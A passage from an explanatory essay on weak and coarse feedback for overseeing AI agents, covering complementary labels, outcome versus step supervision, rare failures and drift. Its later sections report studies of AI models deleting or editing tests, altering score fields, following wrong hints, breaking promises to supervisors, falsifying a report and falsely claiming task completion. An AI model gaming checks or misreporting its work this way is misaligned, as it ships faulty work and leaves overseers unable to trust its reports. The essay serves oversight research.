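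Choosing the specialist at random makes this condition easier to meet than it sounds. Only the specialist in the right field can wrongly rule out the right answer, and in the hospital that specialist sees a quarter of the cases. If every specialist misses 5% of the cases in their own field, only about 1.6% of the "no" labels are wrong, and the estimate is 3.6 points too low. Ordinary labels with a 5% error rate produce almost the same bias. The protocol is therefore less biased than ordinary labels if specialists miss cases in their own field less often than the available generalists give a wrong answer, which seems plausible in medicine.

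Specialists can also claim cases that aren't theirs. With 16 equally common fields, each specialist sees 15 outside cases for every one of their own. If they wrongly claim 5% of the outside cases and miss 5% of their own, 44% of the "yes" labels are wrong, which is a serious problem when most of the information comes from those labels.

The errors do more damage if the same cases mislead both the specialists and the model. Suppose some lung diseases look like heart disease to both the model and the cardiologist. Out of 1,200 cases, a model with 80% accuracy gets 240 wrong, and 60 of these go to the specialist whose field the model wrongly named. If the specialists repeat the persuadable reviewer's mistake and wrongly claim half of the 60, the accuracy estimated from the "no" labels is 90%. If they claim all 60, none of the "no" labels contradict the model, and the estimate is 100%.

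The best evidence on how accurately people rule answers out comes from labeling photographs. With ten classes, Wang, Mai and colleagues found that 3.9% of workers' complementary labels, which name a class the photograph does not belong to, were wrong. Picking these labels at random would give an error rate of only 10%. Their comparison with workers who named the correct class implies an error rate of about 18% for ordinary labels. That is between four and five times the rate for complementary labels, but it would have to be more than nine times that rate for complementary labels to give less bias. With 20 classes, it was about nine times the rate and needed to be 19 times. The workers were not specialists, and most people can name what is in a photograph, so these results may understate how well complementary labels would compare on harder tasks.

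A developer who knows e can correct the estimate by subtracting e and dividing the result by 1 − Ke. Finding e requires some questions with known answers, and the correction again works only if the errors are random.

### Training directly on complementary labels

Researchers first studied complementary labels as a way to train classifiers. *Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017) proposed them so that workers wouldn't have to search a long list for the right class. *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2018) then gave a training loss that works with any model. The developer adds up the losses against all K classes and subtracts K − 1 times the loss against the ruled-out class. If every wrong class is equally likely to be ruled out, the losses against the wrong classes cancel on average, leaving the loss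 against the right one. Yin and colleagues' estimator is the special case in which the loss simply counts mistakes. As in PU learning, the subtraction can make the estimated loss negative, and a similar correction helps.

Models trained on complementary labels from human workers have performed poorly. On ten classes of photographs, Wang, Mai and colleagues got at most 38% accuracy with the workers' labels, compared with 64% with error-free artificial ones and 83% with correct ordinary labels. Removing the workers' mistakes closed most of the gap between the human and artificial labels. Choosing the training settings using only complementary labels lowered accuracy by up to about five more percentage points.

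Mai, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes*, supply the comparison that the oversight experiments lack. They had the same unreliable labeller, a model that reads images and text, either name the class of each photograph or rule one out. They then trained classifiers on the results. The last column shows training on flawless labels that rule out a random wrong class. All figures are percentages of test images classified correctly:

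| Classes | Labeller names the class | Labeller rules one out | Flawless random rule-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85.1 | 81.2 | 65.0 |
| 20 | 33.2 | 50.8 | 20.5 |
| 100 | 36.5 | 46.7 | 5.5 |
| 200 | 16.5 | 32.2 | 4.0 |

Ruling out answers worked clearly better with 20 or more classes, but only with a special procedure. A pretrained network first sorted the photographs into clusters of similar-looking images. For each cluster, the researchers drew four classes at random, and the labeller always chose from those four. With 100 classes, learning that a photograph doesn't show a truck normally leaves 99 possibilities. But if only a few clusters have "truck" among their four options, the label also narrows down which cluster the photograph came from.

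Part of the advantage therefore comes from the network that formed the clusters. The method also used 1,000 correct labels, five for each of 200 classes, to work out which true classes go with which ruled-out ones. The classifier trained on named classes had neither kind of help. The result shows that a developer can get more out of an unreliable labeller by redesigning the question, but it doesn't show that the labeller was more reliable when ruling out a class than when naming one.

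Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real experts may give biased or uncertain answers and that their fields may overlap. They suggest borrowing from methods that already allow for some of this:

- *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* (2017) adjusts the loss for how often people rule out each wrong class, given the right one.
- Feng, Kaneko and colleagues (2019), in *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels*, handle examples for which people have ruled out several classes. They found that treating the set as a whole works better than splitting it into single labels.
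- *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* (2023) lets each class have its own chance of being ruled out and accepts examples with no label at all.

The last of these turns each class into a problem like PU learning, with the ruled-out examples as the confirmed cases. Wang and colleagues note that this method needs the base rate of every class, which a developer can estimate only under the irreducibility assumption. None of the three has been used in an oversight experiment with human specialists.

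### Questions without a list of answers

The protocol works only for multiple-choice questions with at least three options. If there are only two, such as whether a code change is sound or faulty, ruling one out gives the answer, so a complementary label is the same as an ordinary label.

Yin and colleagues argue that developers can turn some open-ended problems into a choice between options, for example by asking the engineers for each component whether a bug is theirs. This works if the list of components includes the cause. But if a bug arises because two components each work as designed but make conflicting assumptions, every engineer can truthfully say "not mine". The estimator will then treat one of those answers as ruling out a wrong option, even though no option was right. A research plan or a long report may have no sensible list of options. Yin and colleagues accept that complementary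 labels may be ill-defined for such work and that their framework would then need revision.

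## Is it enough to judge a whole piece of work instead of its steps?

A supervisor can often tell whether a long report or a software project succeeded, even if it has no sensible list of possible answers. If an AI agent takes 50 steps to repair a program, outcome supervision treats the steps as one bag and labels the whole bag once. Process supervision requires 50 labels, so the supervisor has 50 chances to make a mistake.

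Early experiments favoured step labels. According to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), Uesato and colleagues suggested in 2022 that judging steps might catch errors that outcome-based training overlooks. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues released 800,000 human labels on the steps of mathematical solutions. Their process-supervised model solved 78% of a set of competition problems, substantially more than an outcome-supervised one. Since then, many researchers have tried to avoid the cost of human step labels. Some generate the labels automatically from outcomes, while others, including the developers of DeepSeek-R1, train on outcomes directly.

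### Why a total can be enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that outcome labels can, in principle, be nearly as good as step labels. In their setting, each of the H steps in an attempt earns a reward, but the developer sees only the total. Under a standard condition on the recorded attempts, the data needed to learn a good policy from totals exceeds the data needed with step rewards by at most a polynomial factor in H, such as H² or H³, and not an exponential one like 2^H.

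The method uses least squares to fit a rule that scores single steps, so that the scores in each attempt add up as closely as possible to the recorded total. This resembles proportion matching, with each attempt as a bag. The developer then uses the rule to fill in step rewards for a second set of attempts, and can run any algorithm that needs them.

The learned rule predicts an average total for any policy. Leaving out a constant, the error in that prediction is at most

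H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n)

where n is the number of recorded attempts, M is the number of candidate rules, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and totals run from 0 to 1. To keep the error fixed, n must grow in proportion to H³C, so attempts twice as long may require eight times as many records.

C measures coverage, as the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a given step in a given situation and how often the recorded attempts did. Suppose an agent chooses between two options at each of 20 steps, the recorded attempts chose at random, and the new policy always picks the first option. If the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, C is 2. But only about one in a million recorded attempts (1 in 2^20) contains the new policy's full sequence of choices. Earlier analyses of outcome feedback often depended on the much larger ratio for full sequences,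 but Jia and colleagues showed that the ratio for single steps is enough.

A rule fitted to totals can predict the totals of a new policy correctly even if its step scores are wrong. It may overrate one step and underrate another by the same amount, which leaves the sum unchanged. Suppose many different plans lead to the same situation, and the same kinds of code then follow all of them. If the rule overrated careless plans but not careful ones, no score for the code could correct the totals for both. So errors can cancel throughout the data only if they are nearly the same for every route through a common situation, and then they also cancel for a new policy that passes through the same situations.

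Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, later worked out more exactly how many extra attempts are needed when one total replaces the step rewards. In the worst case, the number of attempts needed grows by a factor of about H, the number of steps, and no method can avoid this. With 50 steps, the developer needs about 50 times as many attempts, but the supervisor gives one judgement per attempt instead of 50, so the number of judgements is about the same. This is similar to how an exact count for a random bag is worth about one correct label.

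Both papers extend their results to comparisons between whole attempts, which RLHF uses. For these comparisons, Jia and colleagues' bound also grows exponentially with the range of possible scores. If one attempt is far better than another, supervisors almost always prefer it, so their choices contain little information about how much better it is.

The coverage condition is a serious obstacle for language models. Developers usually treat all the text so far as the model's situation, so two attempts that differ in one early word never share a situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single steps is then essentially the same as coverage of whole attempts. Their result is most useful where different histories reach the same situation, as in robotics, or a developer can treat differently worded texts as equivalent.

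### How much can a verdict reveal about an early step?

The number of outcomes needed to tell whether one particular step was sound can grow exponentially with the number of steps that follow it (Emadi, 2026, *The Critical Horizon*).

Suppose an attempt is always either on track or off track, and each later step has a 2.5% chance of switching it. After 50 more steps, the effect of an early mistake has shrunk to 0.95^50, or 7.7%, of its original size. A correct verdict on the result is then about as informative about the early step as a direct label would be if 46% of such labels were flipped at random. The developer therefore needs about 170 times as many verdicts on results as correct labels on the step itself.

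In general, let η be the share of the information about a step that survives each later step, which is about 0.9 in this example. Let Δ² measure how strongly a mistake changes the state of the work right after it happens. To judge a step that is k steps from the end, the developer needs at least about

1 / (η^k × Δ²)

outcomes. With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, the developer can judge steps up to about 110 steps from the end if η is 0.9, but only about 32 if η is 0.7. Having the agent finish the work many times from the same point helps only a little if the attempts share mistakes. Emadi found a correlation of about 0.49 between a language model's repeated attempts at grade-school mathematics problems, so any number of them was worth only about two independent ones.

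This formula also allows a rough comparison with unreliable step labels. A label from the reviewer with 30% random errors contains 16% as much information as a correct one. If η is 0.9, a correct verdict on the result is more informative about a step than the reviewer's label when the step is at most 17 steps from the end, and less informative about earlier steps. The persuadable reviewer's errors are systematic. Its labels can't show which steps with persuasive explanations are faulty, so even a weak signal from the outcome is better for those steps.

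A supervisor can also inspect the work partway through. In a 50-step process with η = 0.85 and Δ² = 0.2, judging the first step from final outcomes takes roughly 17,000 attempts. One correct inspection at the midpoint reduces this to about 290. Emadi proves that if information fades at a constant rate, evenly spaced inspections make the hardest-to-judge step as easy to judge as possible. If the rate varies, the supervisor should inspect more often where information fades fastest.

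### Why the two theorems differ

Jia and colleagues need only the total to be right, while Emadi wants to judge a particular step. If later steps tend to repair or ruin an attempt whatever happened before, an early mistake is hard to detect but also has little effect on the result. In the example with 50 later steps, an early mistake lowers the chance of success by less than eight percentage points. A company can often ignore such a mistake if it cares only about the result, but not if it wants to know whether the agent read private files at step 3.

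When one mistake ruins the whole attempt, outcome feedback works much better for an agent that is already good at the task. If an agent gets each of 50 steps right 90% of the time, only 0.5% of its attempts succeed. Nearly all attempts fail even when the first step is right, so it is hard to tell from the outcomes whether that step was a mistake. At 99% accuracy per step, 61% of attempts succeed, so a fatal first step is easy to detect.

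Accuracy at each step also affects coverage. A flawless policy always finishes without a mistake. The agent with 90% accuracy does so in one attempt in 194, so C is at least 194. For the agent with 99% accuracy, the lower bound is only 1.65. Emadi argues that the theorem of Jia and colleagues does not cover long chains of reasoning, because C grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

Ren and Xie prove that if success requires every step to be right, learning can take on the order of 2^H attempts, even when coverage is good and C is a small constant. Suppose each of 20 steps has one right and one wrong option, and the options in the recorded attempts were chosen at random. Only about one attempt in a million succeeds, and every failure gets the same feedback. If the supervisor instead reported how many steps were right, every attempt would provide information. The theorem of Jia and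 colleagues assumes this kind of feedback, a total to which each step contributes separately. A supervisor who reports that a program meets 12 of its 20 requirements therefore gives much more useful feedback than one who reports only that it failed.

Learning from outcomes can take far more attempts than learning from step rewards, even when each attempt is short. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that collect their own data as they learn. They found an efficient method for a broad class of problems, but also constructed a two-step problem in which the rewards depend on d features. Learning that problem from step rewards takes on the order of d² attempts, while learning it from outcomes takes a number that grows exponentially with d.

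### Turning outcomes into step labels

One popular way to get step labels without human reviewers is to have a model finish the attempt many times from each step and record how often it succeeds. Jia and colleagues show that this success rate can be a misleading reward. Suppose an agent can either patch a program or redesign it. The patch works 60% of the time, whatever the agent does next. The redesign always works if the agent then writes a conversion script, and never works otherwise. If the model that finishes the attempts always chooses the patch and never writes the script after a redesign, the redesign gets a success rate of 0%, even though it would always work with the script.

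If each step's reward is the success rate after it, the patch earns 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 over two steps. The redesign and the script earn 0 + 1 = 1, so training favours the patch although the redesign is better. Rewarding the *change* in the success rate fixes this. The patch then earns 0, while the redesign and the script earn −0.6 + 1 = 0.4, which equals their advantage in success rate. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding the change leads to the best policy whichever model finishes the attempts, provided the estimates are accurate.

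Even an accurate success rate doesn't show whether a step is correct, because a model may recover from a bad step. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) avoids these artificial labels with TIPS, a method that trains a language model to review solutions. The model reasons about a solution, labels each step, and then predicts whether the final answer is right. It earns a reward only if this prediction is correct. If checking the steps helps it predict the outcome, training should also make it better at checking steps.

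The researchers tested this on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or report that there is none. The table shows the benchmark's score, out of 100:

| Model and method | Training feedback | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K | Human step labels | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, untrained | None | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, SCAN | Step labels from repeated attempts | 61.7 |
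| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AutoPSV | 3,200 outcomes | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 85.2 |

PRM800K is the dataset that Lightman and colleagues released. The gap between the model trained on it and TIPS doesn't show that human step labels are worse than outcomes, because the underlying models differ. TIPS and SCAN are easier to compare, since both start from the same model. Outcomes in mathematics are easy to check, while the artificial step labels can be wrong, so this comparison is some evidence that reliable coarse feedback can beat unreliable detailed feedback. But AutoPSV also used outcomes and did far worse than SCAN, so much of the success of TIPS must come from letting the model reason before it judges.

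Fan and colleagues also derive a lower limit on how much information the reasoning must contain about the steps. It equals the model's uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning, minus a term for its remaining errors, minus the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if every step label were known. Suppose the outcome starts as a coin toss, so the initial uncertainty is one bit. If the model ends up wrong 10% of the time, the error term is 0.47 bits. If knowing every step label would still leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps.

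The limit falls if the model can guess the outcome without checking the steps, or if the steps only loosely determine the outcome. The second problem may explain why TIPS helped less with AI agents. On a benchmark of agents' attempts, it raised average accuracy at finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points across three models. The best model still reached just 49%.

*FRACTAL* (Makhija, Agrawal et al., 2025) uses learning from label proportions (LLP) and related methods to turn judgements of whole responses into judgements of sentences or steps. For mathematics, it assumes that a solution is correct only if every step is correct. A model first learns step scores that fit the verdicts on whole solutions. The method then labels every step of a correct solution "correct" and at least one step of an incorrect solution "incorrect", and trains a final model on these labels. It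 also uses outside clues, such as how similar a sentence is to the question.

The table shows how often a model scored a random good sentence or step above a random bad one. Guessing would give 50%, so the last column shows how much of the improvement over guessing FRACTAL kept:

| Task | Trained on all detailed labels | FRACTAL | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding answers in a text (MultiSpanQA) | 73.4% | 68.7% | 80% |
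| Checking summaries (AquaMuSe) | 87.8% | 81.5% | 83% |
| Checking summaries (WikiCatSum) | 83.1% | 64.3% | 43% |
| Checking mathematical steps (PRM800K) | 65.2% | 59.3% | 61% |
| Judging relevance from comparisons (QA-Feedback) | 65.2% | 53.7% | 24% |

Makhija and colleagues report that FRACTAL reaches up to 93% of the fully supervised performance with about 10% of the labels. That figure is a ratio of raw scores, which include the 50% that guessing would achieve. Some of FRACTAL's success also comes from the outside clues. On WikiCatSum, an existing model that checks whether one text supports another scored 63.9% without any of the task's labels.

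Training a language model in mathematics on the predicted step scores raised its accuracy to 24.2%, compared with 18.9% for training on whole-response feedback. The results for question answering were mixed. The model's answers shared slightly more words with the reference answers, but according to the published table, an AI judge found them more relevant on only 37% of questions. These experiments treat both the detailed and the coarse labels as correct, so they measure the loss from giving up detail but not the harm from unreliable detailed labels.

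### When detail helped

In *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025), training reward models on step labels worked better than training them on outcomes, even though a language model produced the step labels. The benchmark contains 485 tasks that require an agent to use several tools in sequence, such as a search engine and a calculator. The researchers used each type of reward model to pick the best of several attempts. The models trained on step labels picked a correct attempt 19% more often when the attempts came from a base model and 11% more often when they came from a fine-tuned one.

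The step labels in the training data were probably far from perfect. When Nath and colleagues asked 16 language models to choose between a faulty step and a person's correction of it, the models were right only 58% to 80% of the time. This suggests that such judgements are hard for a machine, though it doesn't measure the error rate of the training labels. Mistakes in detailed labels don't necessarily make coarse feedback better. If the mistakes are fairly random and the labels are cheap, detailed labels may still provide more information than one verdict per attempt.

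*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite for image generation. It used about 5,000 images, each rated for satisfaction by nine people, with the average rating as coarse feedback. For detailed feedback, AI models scored up to 12 attributes, such as whether an image was distorted or showed the requested objects. These attributes are separate qualities of one image instead of steps, but the tradeoff is similar.

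The reward model trained on the coarse ratings predicted people's ratings of new images better than any model that used the detailed scores. This test gave coarse feedback an advantage, because the coarse ratings came from people and the test measured agreement with people. When other people compared images chosen by the two kinds of reward model, they preferred the coarse model's choice 25.6% of the time and the detailed model's 24.9%, and were unsure the rest of the time.

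Collins and colleagues then replaced the human ratings with an artificial rule based on three of the machine-scored attributes. This made the detailed scores correct by definition, and a model trained on the three relevant ones beat the coarse model. Adding irrelevant attributes gave little benefit, and using only irrelevant ones made the model much worse. Detail therefore helped when it was accurate and concerned the right qualities, but nobody knew which qualities mattered for real preferences.

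Asking people for details might not have solved the problem. When people compared images on single attributes, they were often unsure (62.5% of the time for "captivating" and 83.2% for "disturbing"). Judging all eight image-quality attributes also took about 3.5 times as long as giving one overall preference.

### Right results from wrong steps

The theorems on outcome feedback assume that the feedback is correct, at least on average. But even a correct verdict on the result can mislabel the steps. Someone who makes a mistake in a four-option mathematics problem may still pick the right answer by luck, and one bad step can spoil an otherwise good attempt. In 8 of the 50 chains of reasoning that Emadi tested, at least 80% of the steps were right but the final answer was wrong.

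If luck is the only cause, these cases are like random errors, and enough outcomes can make up for them. Shortcuts cause systematic errors. Suppose a company judges 1,000 attempts to repair a program by whether the program then passes its tests. The agent tries to fix the fault in 900 attempts, and 540 of these pass. In the other 100, it deletes the failing test, and all of them pass. Every verdict correctly records whether the program passed, but the success rate is 100% for deleting the test and 60% for trying to fix the fault, so a model would learn that deleting the test is the better step. FRACTAL's rule for mathematics would have the same effect here, because it would label every step of a passing attempt "correct".

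A supervisor who judges whole attempts can also be right for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues point out that most studies of oversight measure whether judges reject flawed solutions, and few measure whether the judges found the real flaw. For example, a supervisor might correctly reject a report that contains a calculation error, but only because its style is clumsy. That supervisor may approve the next calculation error if the report is well written.

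Step labels can prevent some of these errors even when the supervisor can't judge most of the steps. A reviewer who doesn't understand a 50-step repair can still see that the agent deleted a test, and can mark that step wrong much more confidently than they could judge the rest.

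## What can coarse feedback miss once a model is trained on it?

A reviewer may notice that an agent has deleted a test, but a count of faulty changes doesn't show the deletion. Some failures are also too rare to noticeably affect the count, and its meaning can change as training changes the agent.

### Failures too rare to count

Suppose one change in 10,000 wipes customer data. A bag of 100 changes contains 0.01 such changes on average. If the supervisor counts faults of every kind, a data wipe raises the count by only one, while a random bag's count typically differs from the average by 4.6 through chance alone.

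Counting disasters separately hardly helps with training. The right count is zero for 99 bags out of 100, so a model that always predicts zero fits nearly all of them and is off by one percentage point on the remaining one. Squared error also penalises a dangerous estimate too lightly. If the true rate is one in 10,000, estimates of zero and two in 10,000 have the same squared error, though only the first would lead a company to ignore the danger. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes scoring rules that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates.

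Unreliable per-example labels do not solve this problem. The reviewer who misjudges 30% of changes would have a 70% chance of catching the disaster but would also raise about 3,000 false alarms. UK AISI warns that auditors may struggle to stay attentive when nearly everything they see is fine.

A more useful coarse judgement is "none of these failed". If the true failure rate is r, the chance that n random outputs are all clean is (1 − r)^n. For a rate of 0.1% and 3,000 outputs, this is 5%, so 3,000 clean outputs rule out any rate above about 0.1% with 95% confidence. In general, n clean outputs rule out rates above about 3/n at the same confidence. A supervisor might give this verdict for a whole week's changes by checking that no customer data has gone missing.

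This limit holds only if the verdict is reliable. If the check catches only half of disasters, the limit doubles to 0.2%, and if it can't detect some kind of disaster, a clean result provides no limit for that kind. Even a perfect check of 3,000 outputs would miss the one-in-10,000 failure 74% of the time, and the same agent would then cause about 100 disasters in a million changes. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives this difference in scale between testing and deployment as its main reason for forecasting failures instead of relying on a test set alone.

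When a bag fails, engineers can often find the change responsible without reading every change. They install half of the changes on a copy of the system, see whether the failure recurs, and keep halving the group that contains the fault. This takes about seven tests for a bag of 100. Since 99 bags in 100 are clean, checking 10,000 changes takes about 107 tests, one for each of the 100 bags and seven more for the bag that fails. The method works only if a single change causes the failure on its own and engineers can reproduce the failure quickly.

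Supervisors can also look where failures are most likely. Suppose a filter sets aside the most suspicious 1% of changes, and these include 90% of the disasters. Reading 1,000 of them would reveal about nine disasters, while 1,000 random changes would contain 0.1 on average. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea while a language model is still writing. It uses the model's internal activity to identify unfinished outputs that seem likely to end in failure, and moves more of the sampling budget to those. But no such method helps much with disasters that show no warning signs.

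### When the agent changes

A count describes the agent that wrote the counted work. Suppose a reward model learned from records made when 30% of changes were faulty. Of the faulty changes, 60% came without a test, compared with 20% of the sound ones. The table shows what a missing test means at other base rates:

| Base rate of faults | Risk if the change has no test | Risk if it has one |
|---|---|---|
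| 5% | 14% | 3% |
| 30% (when the reward model learned) | 56% | 18% |
| 60% | 82% | 43% |

Suppose the company blocks every change with a predicted risk above 40%. If training has lowered the base rate to 5%, the old reward model still predicts a 56% risk for changes without tests, so the company blocks them all, though 86% are sound. If the base rate has risen to 60%, the company should block every change, but the old reward model predicts an 18% risk for changes with tests, so the company lets them through.

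If everything else has stayed the same, the developer can easily correct for this by multiplying the odds of a fault by the same factor for every change, which leaves the ranking of the changes as it was. Like a constant bias in the counts, this kind of drift does little harm in RLHF.

Training also changes what faulty work looks like. A policy that earns reward by avoiding the faults the reward model detects will still make the others. If training removes every fault in changes without tests, all the remaining faults are in changes with tests, and a missing test, the reward model's best warning sign, no longer helps to find them.

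The supervisor's accuracy can drift in the same way. The UK AISI post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that people are wrong about only a small share of questions, though nobody knows which. That share depends on which questions people are asked. Suppose a reviewer misjudges only one kind of code change, which makes up 1% of the changes humans write. If it makes up 20% of an AI agent's changes, the reviewer's error rate rises from 1% to 20% with no change in skill.

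Coarse feedback is well suited to measuring the base rate again. To estimate a rate near 30% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 320 correct labels or one exact count of a random bag of 320. The reviewer with 30% random errors would need to supply about 2,300 labels. Getting the same precision for each of 20 kinds of change takes about 6,500 correct labels or 20 exact counts.

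The delay in getting coarse feedback may be a bigger problem than the expense of labels. If faults take three months to appear and the company trains a new version every month, its latest complete figures describe an agent three versions old. As a compromise, the company could carefully check a small random sample of each new version's work and order a full count only if the result differs substantially from the old figure. A sample of 100 has a standard error of about five percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 30% to 5%, but it would probably miss a rare new kind of fault.

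### Two rules that fit the same counts

A model can learn the wrong rule even when the agent is fixed and the counts are exact. Suppose one bag contains 100 changes to the payment system, 40 of them faulty, and another contains 100 changes to the website, 10 of them faulty. The real cause of the faults is that 40 of the payment changes and 10 of the website changes lack an input check.

A model that gives every payment change a 40% risk and every website change a 10% risk fits both counts exactly. So does a model that rejects the 50 changes without an input check. The first model has learned only to tell the two topics apart, so a policy trained on its scores could earn more reward by avoiding payment work, or by making payment code look like website code, without adding any input checks.

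UK AISI notes that infinitely many functions can match the same training data and differ elsewhere. Which one a model learns depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies that come from its architecture and training method. In this example, a rule based on topic is probably easier to learn, because the topic is obvious from the file names.

Collecting more bags with the same pattern doesn't help. The developer needs a bag in which quality differs from what the topic would suggest, such as 100 payment changes that all have the input check. The topic rule predicts 40 faults in this bag and the correct rule predicts none, so the developer can tell which rule is right from even a rough count. But to build this bag, someone must already suspect that input checks matter.

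Here, 22 unreliable labels can provide good evidence on a question that the two exact counts leave completely open. If the reviewer with 30% random errors judges 11 payment changes with the check and 11 without it, they will on average reject 30% of the changes with the check and 70% of those without it, a gap of about two standard errors. If only topic mattered, the expected rejection rate would be the same for both groups.

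Per-example labels don't always prevent a model from learning a shortcut. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of recognising the disease. If some hospitals have more pneumonia patients than others, the hospital is a useful clue even when every image has its own label. Training on counts by hospital would encourage this shortcut even more, because a model could fit the counts perfectly without using any evidence of disease in the image.

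### Raising the score without doing better work

A policy can also improve an aggregate score by changing what goes into it. Suppose a team's agent writes 100 changes a week, 30 of them faulty, and the company rewards a low fault rate. If the agent adds 100 trivial spelling fixes, the rate falls from 30% to 15%, but customers still get 30 faulty changes. The reward is misleading even though the count is exact. Counting faults per completed task, on tasks the agent didn't choose, would prevent this.

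*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* studied similar shortcuts in four controlled environments. Language models learned to copy text that scored well on automatic measures, to overstate their confidence in their answers, and to alter a score field that the environment left exposed. In some cases the ordinary performance score stayed level or rose while the shortcut spread, so a developer watching that score would have seen no sign of the problem.

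A model can pick up a bad habit in training even if nothing in the reward favours it. Suppose half of a model's answers follow a hint from the user. Those answers are right 75% of the time, and the others are right 25% of the time. If a round of training makes each right answer 1.2 times as likely and each wrong answer 0.8 times as likely, the share of answers that follow the hint rises from 50% to 55%. This happens because answers that follow the hint are correct more often, even though the reward depends only on correctness.

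Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this trait hitchhiking. For a trait that depends only on the prompt and the answer, they show that

change in the trait's average = covariance of the trait and ω

where ω is the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability. This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection.

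One experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint such as "Another person suggested D", and the model earned a reward only for a correct answer. When the training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, the trained models ignored wrong hints. When the hints were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of the three training runs at each level produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint. One of three runs did so when the hints were right half the time. A model trained without hints answered 99% of the questions correctly, so the model could learn the arithmetic without relying on hints.

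Soubki and colleagues recommend measuring unwanted traits throughout training instead of only at the end, and suggest subtracting a penalty for those traits from the reward. Both require a developer to think of the trait first. Their equation explains a change after it has happened but doesn't forecast the rest of a training run.

### Learning what the grader rewards

A more general strategy is for the model to work out what the grader rewards and produce that. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that shares their aims.

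The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy read the reverse. Both then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although the task could not be finished without it. The models were checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise:

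| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more than the early one's on what it thought the grader wanted. It was less honest than the early checkpoint under one belief about the grader and more honest under the other. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report.

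Redwood Research had trained two other models in the study on programming tasks with a kind of outcome supervision, rewarding any solution that passed the tests without judging the steps. Both models learned to edit the test files. A change in the grader's supposed taste in coding style shifted the behaviour of one, a version of gpt-oss-120b, by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For the other, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew from 2 points before the training to 15 after it. This is evidence that rewarding results can encourage reward-seeking when the agent can tamper with the test. Nobody trained matching models on step labels, so it doesn't show that the lack of detail in the feedback was the cause.

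The o3 evidence also comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce reward-seeking, but it does not always do so.

When a model learns a wrong rule, the usual fix is to vary its training more, in the hope that the rule will fail somewhere. Højmark and colleagues doubt this works here, because a model that predicts every grader correctly earns full reward everywhere. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a simple mathematical model, even suggests that variety makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework that could help test such arguments by measuring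 which training pressures make a trait more common.

For now, the best response is probably to repeat the belief test during training. Højmark and colleagues suggest that developers could treat a sudden rise in sensitivity to the grader as a warning that the grader is rewarding something they don't want. However, the test requires a lot of training. Their comparison of coding styles used 36 separately trained models for each o3 checkpoint.

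### Are flawed per-example labels any safer?

In the arithmetic experiment, some models learned to follow wrong hints even though they received a correct verdict on every answer, so detailed feedback alone is not enough to prevent this. If the labels also contain systematic errors, the policy can learn to exploit those too.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that training an AI system on human approval concentrates its mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them. Training on the persuadable reviewer's labels has this effect because it makes persuasive changes more common, so approval rises while the share of sound changes falls.

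The UK AI Security Institute paper also cites developers' own evaluations on impossible or unfinished work. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had completed the task in 29% of samples. A reviewer who reads only the final report could easily reward a false claim of completion.

An agent could game counts of later failures in a different way, by introducing faults that appear only after the counting period ends. A persuasive explanation wouldn't help it under the company's removal records, because the explanation doesn't stop faulty code from failing. Counts are therefore safer than per-example labels against tricks that work by impressing the reader, while labels are safer against tricks the supervisor can recognise on sight, such as deleting a test. Using both makes cheating harder, because the agent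 must then fool the reviewer and delay the failure.

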